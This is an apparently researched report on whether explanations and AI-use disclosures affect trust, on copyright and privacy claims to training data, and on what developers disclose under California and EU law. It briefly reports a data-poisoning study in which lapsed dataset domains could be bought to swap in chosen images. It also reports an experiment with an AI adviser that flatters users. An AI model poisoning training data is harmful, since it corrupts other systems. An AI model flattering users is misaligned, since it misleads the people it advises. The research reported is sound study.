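Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures for full traces don't support this, since acceptance rose only for the right answers. The conclusion better fits another group, who read an argument in favour of each answer and accepted 74.0 per cent of the right ones and 58.0 per cent of the wrong ones. The most promising results came from people who read arguments both for and against each answer, and accepted 67.7 per cent of the right ones and 46.9 per cent of the wrong ones. But each group made only about a hundred judgements of each kind, so chance alone would often produce a difference of seven points. A larger experiment would have to confirm that reading arguments on both sides helps.

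The participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0 per cent of the time and the traces 56.5 per cent. But a different model had written those arguments after the first one had answered, so the texts people found most helpful had played no part in the answer. A feeling of understanding is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation shows how the AI actually reached its answer.

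Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that the layout of the reasoning matters too. They planted errors in some traces and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find them. Participants located the planted error 95.5 per cent of the time when the reasoning ran in plain steps, but only 57.1 per cent of the time when it set out a plan and then followed it. With the planned format, they also saw errors in sound reasoning more than twice as often. The planned format was still the favourite, though its lead of 13 votes to 11 is too small to show that people clearly prefer the format that serves them worse. The votes do show that a company can't find the most useful format by asking customers which one they like.

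### Professionals at work

Most of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar problems for a small payment. Professionals may use explanations better because they can compare them with their own training. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* with eight professionals who examine overnight sleep recordings for arousals, brief disturbances that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The professionals worked without AI, with an AI that only marked arousals, and with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it.

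The transparent version was most useful for checking work the professionals had already done. This use improved the median score for identifying individual arousals by about 30 per cent compared with the version that gave no explanation. Seven of the eight professionals were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none, though most preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster. A hospital that followed their preference would save time but might lose some of the benefit.

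Eight people are too few to say much about professionals in general. The researchers had trained the AI on the clinical scoring they used as one of their standards, so a participant could do better against that standard simply by agreeing with the AI more often. They therefore added a second standard, based on the combined judgement of several people. The experiment is still a useful counterweight to the ones with the public, because it shows that transparency can improve the work of people who know the subject and have already formed a view.

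### Trust in people who use AI

Disclosing AI use gives people information about the user rather than the system, and it affects trust quite differently from an explanation. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not disclose it. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a news release from the researchers' university, more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that AI had helped with the grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent.

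Schilke and Reimann tried several ways to reduce the loss of trust. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The researchers argue that trust falls because people see using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the work, and therefore as less legitimate.

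Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Whether this gives people a reason to disclose it depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a client would trust a designer 20 points less if she admitted using AI, and 30 points less if someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is one in two, staying silent lowers the client's trust by 15 points on average, which is less than if she admitted it. Silence preserves more trust on average until the chance of exposure passes two in three. A client who punishes disclosure and cannot detect concealment therefore rewards designers who hide their use of AI.

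The lower trust may be justified. A student may reasonably think that a professor who delegates grading to a chatbot will notice less about her essay. Whether she is right depends on how well the chatbot grades, which she can't learn from the disclosure. Disclosure can also lower trust in a writer without lowering trust in the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which a label saying that AI had been used didn't change people's trust in the quality of a text, but made them think its author was less qualified and less hard-working.

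None of this shows that a developer would lose trust by publishing where its training data came from. Schilke and Reimann tested only what happens when people disclose that they used AI in their work, and disclosing training data may well have a different effect. A client who hears that a designer used AI learns how she did her work, while an illustrator who reads a list of training sources learns whether the developer asked permission.

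### Labels and detail

News organisations have to decide how much to tell readers about their use of AI. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, asked 40 people to read short articles that an AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line notice that an AI tool had been used. The other group read articles with a paragraph describing what the AI had done, including a note that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

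The single-line disclosure made little difference to trust. The paragraph-long disclosure reduced it, but the fall was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, where the average score dropped from 9.94 to 9.18 out of 15. Scores for political articles hardly changed. Readers chose to subscribe to the fictional outlet in 50 per cent of sessions without disclosure, 44 per cent with the single line and 28 per cent with the paragraph. The fall to 28 per cent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yet 22 of the 34 people whose answers the researchers analysed preferred the paragraph to the single line.

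Lower trust may be what a good disclosure should produce, even if it seems paradoxical that people ask for information that makes them trust less. Readers who learn that a machine drafted most of an article have some reason to be more careful with it, and those who saw a disclosure also checked the articles' sources more often. However, most people said in interviews that they had checked a source because the topic interested them. The articles without a disclosure also always came first, so tiredness or practice with the task could explain some of the change.

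The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants because they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though they were in a laboratory and had been told to read it. Many more people would presumably miss it outside the laboratory. Several participants compared the longer version to the cookie notices that everyone accepts without reading. Some suggested a short label that opens into a longer account, which would at least let interested readers find the detail.

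Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to disclose deepfakes. Prajod and colleagues note that the Act leaves most uses of AI in journalism to the news organisations themselves.

Whether such labels protect people depends on their wording. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who received advice from an AI that tended to flatter them. A basic label identifying the adviser as AI had no detectable effect compared with no label. Warnings that the AI was sycophantic made people see it as slightly less trustworthy and objective, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had only a limited effect on its influence on them.

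Research on social media shows a similar pattern. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. In one of the experiments it reviews, both kinds made people believe misleading posts less, but a label that only identified a post as AI-made did little to change whether people intended to engage with it. A warning about harm was better at discouraging them from sharing it. This is unsurprising, since AI-made material is often accurate and people also produce plenty that isn't. A duty to identify AI may still be justified because people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, but identifying AI shouldn't be mistaken for warning about errors.

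The gap between attitude and behaviour appears even when people receive much more than a label. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set out the claims in an AI's answers to questions about research and the evidence for each. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but the experiment found no significant change in how far they relied on its answers. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change, and the researchers suggest that time pressure may have kept some participants from editing the answers.

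### What surveys can show

Surveys cover far more people than experiments do, but their questions are usually about AI in general. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) uses several of the largest surveys to compare Denmark and Romania. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 48.4 per cent of Danes surveyed in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest share in the EU, compared with 17.8 per cent of Romanians, the lowest. The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, found in spring 2026 that 67 per cent of Danes and 25 per cent of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament.

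In a global study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, trust in AI averaged 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania. The study surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025. If familiarity or a general habit of trust made people trust AI, the Danish score should have been much higher than the Romanian one. The small difference between the countries may mean little, because the Romanian sample was unusually well educated, with 56 per cent holding a degree. But it provides no evidence that widespread use has made Danes trust AI more.

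Across all the countries in the KPMG study, trust in AI was by far most strongly linked to confidence in the organisations that develop AI and the rules that govern it (coefficient 0.62). Its link to knowledge of AI and training in it was much weaker (0.11). This resembles the Viennese residents' preference for a tool built by researchers, and suggests that institutions may matter more to public trust than explanations do. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who already like AI may give favourable answers about both the technology and its regulation.

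Surveys of this kind cannot show what would happen if a developer disclosed more. Lucau and colleagues point out that a comparison between countries also cannot show whether the individuals who use AI most are the ones who trust it. The wording of the question matters too. A Reuters Institute survey found that 32 per cent of Danes trusted ChatGPT, but someone who trusts it to suggest a recipe may not trust it to read a contract.

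Surveys can't show whether people's trust in AI is calibrated, because they don't compare that trust with how well the particular systems people use perform. Experiments make this comparison for single answers, with mixed results. People often accept an error more readily when it comes with a fluent explanation, and they do better when they have their own evidence to check the answer against.

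## Who has a claim to training data, and why do such disputes discourage disclosure?

Suppose an illustrator posts a portrait of her neighbour on a website for artists, and a developer collects it for training. The illustrator, the neighbour, the website and the developer may all call the resulting data theirs. Each may be partly right, because "data ownership" covers several claims that different people can hold over one file. If the illustrator suspects that the developer copied her work, she needs records that only the developer has. But publishing exactly what it collected would show her, the neighbour and the website whom to complain to, which gives the developer a reason not to disclose it.

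### Claims to the same picture

Copyright belongs first to the person who made the work, or often to her employer if she made it as part of her job. The holder can forbid others to copy the work, charge them for permission, or sell the copyright, so a drawing's copyright may belong to an agency or publisher instead of the artist. Copyright covers the drawing but not its style, so a model may lawfully produce new pictures in the artist's style. Whether the developer could lawfully copy her drawings to train the model is a separate question.

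The neighbour has no copyright in the portrait, but data-protection law gives him rights over information about himself, whoever recorded it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation he can ask what a company holds about him, object to its use and sometimes have it erased. Unlike the illustrator, he can't sell these rights. The developer doesn't always need his consent either, because it can rely on a "legitimate interest" if his interests don't outweigh it. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this argument when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A company that doesn't get personal data directly from the people concerned must normally inform them, but not if this would take disproportionate effort, as a developer that has collected billions of web pages can easily argue.

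A website's claim comes from contract. Its terms of use may forbid scraping (the automated copying of pages), but they bind only people who have agreed to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California rejected a claim by Meta against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid visitors who had not logged in from scraping public pages. Websites also sell access to material that others created. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, yet Reddit licenses the posts to Google, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic for taking them without an agreement.

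A developer may have a trade secret in how it assembled its training data, if it takes reasonable steps to keep this secret. Its choice of sources, its filters and its proportions of code, books and web pages could all qualify, even if it owns none of the works. It can sue an employee who takes this information to a competitor, but not a competitor who works it out independently. Protection ends once the information is public, so a developer that publishes too much can't regain that protection.

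Some communities claim a right to govern data collectively. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record phrases in the Māori language. It gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. Neither copyright nor data protection law fits a collective claim well. Copyright normally belongs to particular people or companies and eventually expires, and data protection law gives rights to individuals. The licence binds those who accept it, but Te Hiku can't enforce it against a developer unless it can find out that the developer used the recordings. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech-recognition system on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet and didn't publish a list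 of the recordings.

These claims can conflict even when nobody is acting badly. The illustrator may want the developer to publish a list that includes her portrait of the neighbour, but he may not want his name and face on it.

### Fair use and the European opt-out

Developers who train on copyrighted work without permission rely mainly on fair use in the United States and on an exception for text and data mining in the EU.

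Fair use is a defence that a court considers after the copying has happened. The court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is "transformative", and more likely to be fair, if it has a new purpose and doesn't merely replace the original. Because no factor is decisive and the outcome depends heavily on the evidence, a developer can't know in advance whether a court will find its copying lawful.

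An exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations. Developers don't have to pay the owners, but owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, for example by machine-readable means if the material is online. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that the opt-out works only if software can recognise a reservation automatically and its validity is not in doubt.

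Owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors, called crawlers, should avoid. The illustrator can use it to block every crawler, but then search engines can't properly list her site and clients may not find her. To block only the crawlers that collect data for AI, she has to name each one, which she can't do if its operator hasn't announced it. Even if she could name them all, a developer can get her pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies much of the web and gives the copies to anyone who wants them. Her drawings may also appear on the sites of clients and fans, where she doesn't control robots.txt. Opting out doesn't affect copies that were already made, and unless the developer discloses its sources, she can't tell whether it respected her choice.

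An opt-in rule would require developers to find whoever can grant permission and get it first. Biga objects that this would give too many people a veto. He estimates that by 2035 an opt-out would preserve €942 billion in additional EU output compared with an opt-in, out of a possible €1.2 trillion with no restrictions. Meta paid for his research, and his figures are based on the assumption that an opt-in would substantially slow AI development. He acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners.

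### Bartz and Kadrey

Two rulings in the same federal court in California, two days apart in June 2025, show how uncertain fair use is. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train the company's Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, even if the company later used some of them for a lawful purpose.

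The case then became a class action on behalf of the owners of the pirated books, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments were due by 15 November, according to PayAuthors's *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). Two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

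Anthropic had good reason to settle even though it had won on training. American law lets the owner of a promptly registered work claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement pays for past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It also left out books whose owners had not registered them in time, and many illustrators never register their drawings. No higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

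Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with part of Alsup's reasoning almost immediately. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to their market, and they had produced no evidence of it. He ruled for Meta but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copied a sentence. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one child doesn't produce competing books at the speed and scale of a model.

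The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup considered the downloading of books for a permanent library separately from the training, while Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. Admitting that it took books from a pirate library could therefore be very expensive for a company before one judge and much less so before another.

In June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that the question was new and that judges had already disagreed on it (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). On 25 February 2027 he will hear motions that could decide related cases, and the first trial, in Entrepreneur Media's case, should start on 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). In New York, OpenAI and its co-defendants have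 asked a judge to decide a large group of consolidated cases in their favour without a trial.

### Rulings in Europe

European courts are also divided. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in a data set from LAION, a German non-profit that had published links to almost six billion images with captions. He sued over the copy that LAION made while checking the picture against its caption. The regional court in Hamburg rejected his claim in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. According to *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, a commentary by the law firm Revera, the court left open whether the exception that commercial developers use would also apply. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg held that it would. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use, but the court held that the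 ban, written in ordinary English, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Kneschke could sue only because LAION had published its list. Without it, he might never have known about the copy.

In November 2025 two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed a court in Munich that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held, in a judgment open to appeal, that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was copying, and that the mining exception did not cover it. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled, under British law, that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store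 them. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It later obtained permission to appeal on the question of copies. The rulings may differ partly because the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce whole texts.

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI, but on 3 November 2026 it received advice in its first such case, *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles both to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Szpunar (2026), an advocate general whose advice does not bind the judges, recommends in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the court decline to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He addresses them anyway, but warns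 that some of his views on them are provisional.

A press release from the Tribunal de Justicia (2026), the EU's Court of Justice, summarises the rest of his advice. He thinks the mining exception generally permits training, but that a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right if it retrieves an article and repeats its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports the facts doesn't infringe the right in this way, because nobody owns the news. It also matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The judges are still deliberating.

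The opinion's economic assumptions are open to dispute. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. He objects that no competition authority has confirmed the central premise, that publishers can bargain. This premise matters because a right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that can't afford to use it.

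### What a detailed disclosure costs

The Hungarian publisher's difficulty suggests why a developer might prefer to be vague about its training data. An owner who can't show that a developer used her work may have no case, and a detailed disclosure supplies the missing evidence.

The following numbers are invented, apart from the damages, which are roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay for each book. Suppose a developer has copied 100,000 works without permission. If it publishes a full list, half the owners bring a claim. If it says only that it used "publicly available data", one in twenty does. Either way, each claim has a 40 per cent chance of success. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a regulator fines the developer $20 million for the vague statement, which is an expected cost of $2 million, or $20 per work.

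| Per work | Full list | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 40% | 40% |
| Damages if it succeeds | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected damages | $600 | $60 |
| Expected penalty for vagueness | $0 | $20 |
| Expected total | $600 | $80 |

The full list costs the developer $60 million on average and the vague statement $8 million, so even a certain fine of $20 million would not change its choice. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $540 million. The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, so only a company with a turnover above $18 billion could be fined that much.

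Because damages grow with the number of works copied, a fixed fine of this size gives developers who copied few works enough reason to publish a full list, but not those who copied the most. A developer that had copied only 3,000 works would expect to pay $1.8 million after publishing a full list and about $2.2 million after a vague statement. A developer with a valid licence for every work also does better to publish, because no claim against it would succeed. The illustrator might then treat vagueness as a sign of guilt, but only a weak one, since honest developers can have other reasons for it.

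The example leaves out some complications. A published list makes copying easier to prove, so claims might succeed more often. But owners in the United States have three years to sue, and many courts start counting when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it, so a developer that publishes early could be safe from old claims sooner. Courts could also award higher damages against developers who hide what they copied. In the example, concealment makes claims ten times rarer, so damages would have to be ten times higher, or $30,000 per work, to remove the advantage even without a fine. American law already allows more than that for wilful infringement.

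The *Kadrey* case fits this calculation. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, in February 2023, named Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, among its training data, and the authors cited this when they sued that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described only a new mix of publicly available data. The lawsuit can hardly explain the whole change, since it came less than two weeks before the second paper, but later developers could see what the first paper's disclosure had led to. More facts about sourcing then brought more claims, and in January 2025 Chhabria let the authors add some about Meta's alleged use of torrents, as PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) recounts. People who download a file by torrent often upload parts of it to others, so Meta may have distributed books as well as copied them.

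Owners can't count on a lawsuit to produce the missing information. When publishers asked which magazines Meta had used for training, it listed nine issues from a 17-year period. A judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Authors and publishers suing Meta sought evidence about torrents and licensing from OpenAI and Anthropic, but another judge refused the same month to make the companies hand it over, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

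### Developers' reasons and the reply

Developers rarely give legal risk as their reason for secrecy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose how the company had built the training data, citing competition and safety. The competition argument has some merit, because finding a good mixture of data takes many costly experiments, and a competitor that could read the result would avoid that expense. xAI made a similar argument about trade secrets when it sued California over the state's training-data law.

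Security is a less obvious reason to withhold training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image data sets that, like LAION's, consist of published links. Some links led to web addresses whose registration had lapsed. The researchers calculated that by spending $60 on these addresses, an attacker could have replaced 0.01 per cent of the images in a data set with images of their choice, which may be enough to corrupt a model's output on chosen subjects. But openness also helped to make LAION's data safer. Later that year researchers at Stanford used the published links to identify more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the data set.

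Developers also sign licences that require confidentiality. A publisher may not want its other customers to know the price it accepted, and a developer may not want competitors to know which archive it licensed.

Rights holders can answer that most of these reasons justify secrecy about how a developer uses its data, while they are asking which works it used. A developer could confirm that it used a particular drawing without revealing how it filtered the data or how much weight it gave to drawings. It could name a licensed archive without giving the price. Knowing that it copied a certain illustrator's work would be of little use to a competitor, and if secrecy helps the developer mainly by preventing her from suing, the case for treating that fact as a trade secret is weak. The rights holders' argument is weaker when they request a complete list of sources, because a competitor could use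 it to reconstruct much of the training mixture. A search service limited to single works would reveal much less, as would an inspection by someone bound to secrecy.

They also dispute the idea that developers had no alternative to copying first. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents American rights holders, argues in a brief for the New York cases that robust markets for training licences already exist, and that a developer's knowing use of pirated material should count heavily against fair use. A developer that had bought licences would have much less to fear from a list. However, licences don't necessarily help the people who made the work. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by copyright scholars about the *Like Company* case, warns that a hasty decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy that leaves open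 both creators' consent and how they share the revenue. If the illustrator signed her rights over to an agency, the agency can license her drawings for training, and her contract determines what she receives.

The *Bartz* settlement shows that listing individual works is feasible. Authors could search an online list of the 482,000 books by title to see whether theirs was included. The list appeared only after Anthropic had agreed how much to pay for each book, when it had less reason to fear revealing which books were on it.

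## What do developers disclose about training data, and what have disclosure laws changed?

Before August 2025, no general law in the EU or the United States required developers to publicly describe their training data, and the risk of lawsuits gave them a reason to reveal little. The best record of what they chose to reveal is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published in three editions since 2023. Foundation models are large models that serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots.

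### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 indicators. Each indicator specifies what the company has to disclose, with an example of a sufficient disclosure, and the company gets a point if it meets that standard. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Twenty of them concern training data, including how the company acquired and processed it and which languages and subjects it covers, so a company could disclose nothing about its training data and still score 80.

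The data indicators also cover less than the illustrator needs to know. For each way of acquiring data, such as crawling or licensing, one indicator requires the company to disclose its top five sources. A company could satisfy it by naming five very large websites, and she would learn nothing unless she had posted her drawings on one of them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
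| Who compiled the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the editions are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025 only 30 per cent of the companies they approached agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers also replaced some indicators that year and made others harder to satisfy. Four of the 13 companies were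 new to the index and scored low: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four the average would have been about 49.

But some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used to build its model and how much carbon this emitted, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points, half its score, and OpenAI lost 14. Harder indicators can hardly explain all of this, because Amazon was scored on the same ones and lost only 2.

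IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition, and IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much a company cares about transparency, since companies face no general pressure either way. Customers may exert some pressure, though. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. A bank buying a model has bargaining power that a free chatbot's users lack, because it can refuse to sign until it knows where the data came from.

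A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about its data. The five companies that published weights scored higher on average than the others, but three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. In all three editions, training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to change this, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

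### What the laws require

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before offering Californians a new or substantially changed generative AI system. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics the summary must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of the data sets, the kinds of data in them, the approximate number of data points and how the data serves the system's purpose. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it contains personal information or material protected by intellectual property law. The remaining topics include data cleaning, the dates of collection and first use,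 and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law contains no penalty of its own. A state legislative committee expected California to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The law does not exempt small companies, but it does exempt systems whose only purpose is security, aircraft operation or national defence.

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, and the European Commission's AI Office issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in which developers identify themselves and the model, list their data sources, and explain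 how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The list of sources has separate parts for public data sets, private data sets, crawled websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources.

This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. According to the Act's preamble, the summaries are meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. California's legislators mainly wanted to help consumers choose between products. Neither law requires a developer to list the individual works it used.

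### The summaries that developers published

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, and found five, none from a major developer. The prospect of fines evidently led more developers to publish. By 7 August, a few days after fines became possible, the group's AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80, according to its online table, *GPAI Training Transparency*. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs.

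However, it has not closed the gap. In December the Lab listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could not find one, up from 20 in August. The share of models with a summary fell slightly, from 39 of 59 to 80 of 126. These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models and the Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Google had the most models on the list, with 14.

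The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. Blankvoort and colleagues break these qualities into 242 checks, 46 of them on crawled data. The table shows some of the results as of early December.

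| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha, Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
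| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, only 11 earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+. The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects that release their models openly. These developers also tend to have less to hide. Pleias, a French company, trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, and Bria trains its image generators on licensed pictures, so neither gives copyright holders much reason to sue. The Lab may also have missed small developers with poor summaries or none.

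The grades reflect the Lab's own reading of the Act, and the AI Office may read it differently. The Lab also can't verify that a summary is true. It can catch a developer that contradicts itself or leaves a field empty, but it could still give an A to a false account of data that only the developer has seen.

The omissions that the Lab described in August are easier to verify, since anyone can check the summaries. The template asks which domains a developer crawled, but the Lab found no developer that named specific websites. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used. Some, including Mistral, did not name their own crawlers. The wording was often vague too. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it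 did. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

Google published a single document for a whole family of models, which makes it hard to tell what data went into any one of them. Anthropic and Mistral published a summary for each model, and the Lab found that these summaries often revealed important differences between models in the same family.

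IBM leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet four of its Granite models are on the Lab's list of missing summaries and none of the 80 summaries comes from IBM. Writer, also in the index's top three, has two models on the list. xAI is tied for last place in the index but has two summaries, both graded in the C range.

The index's researchers check whether a company has made certain facts about its flagship model public, including in a report the company writes for the index. The Lab looks for a specific document, on the official template, for every model that needs one. IBM may have disclosed most of the same facts elsewhere, or published summaries that the Lab didn't find. Its score of 95 also dates from before the AI Office could impose fines. A single transparency score can't show that IBM's disclosures may tell a business choosing a supplier all it needs to know, while a copyright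 holder looking for the document that EU law promises her finds nothing.

### An illustrator's search

Suppose the illustrator suspects that OpenAI trained an image generator on a portrait she posted in 2021. She starts with the company's California disclosure, which, according to Popular AI, covers the company's systems together. OpenAI groups its data into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. Her portrait fits the dates and the description of public material, but so does most of what people posted online in those years.

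The EU summary should be more specific, but she may have trouble finding it. The Lab eventually found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation. The Lab gave the summary for GPT Images 2.0, one of OpenAI's image generators, a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

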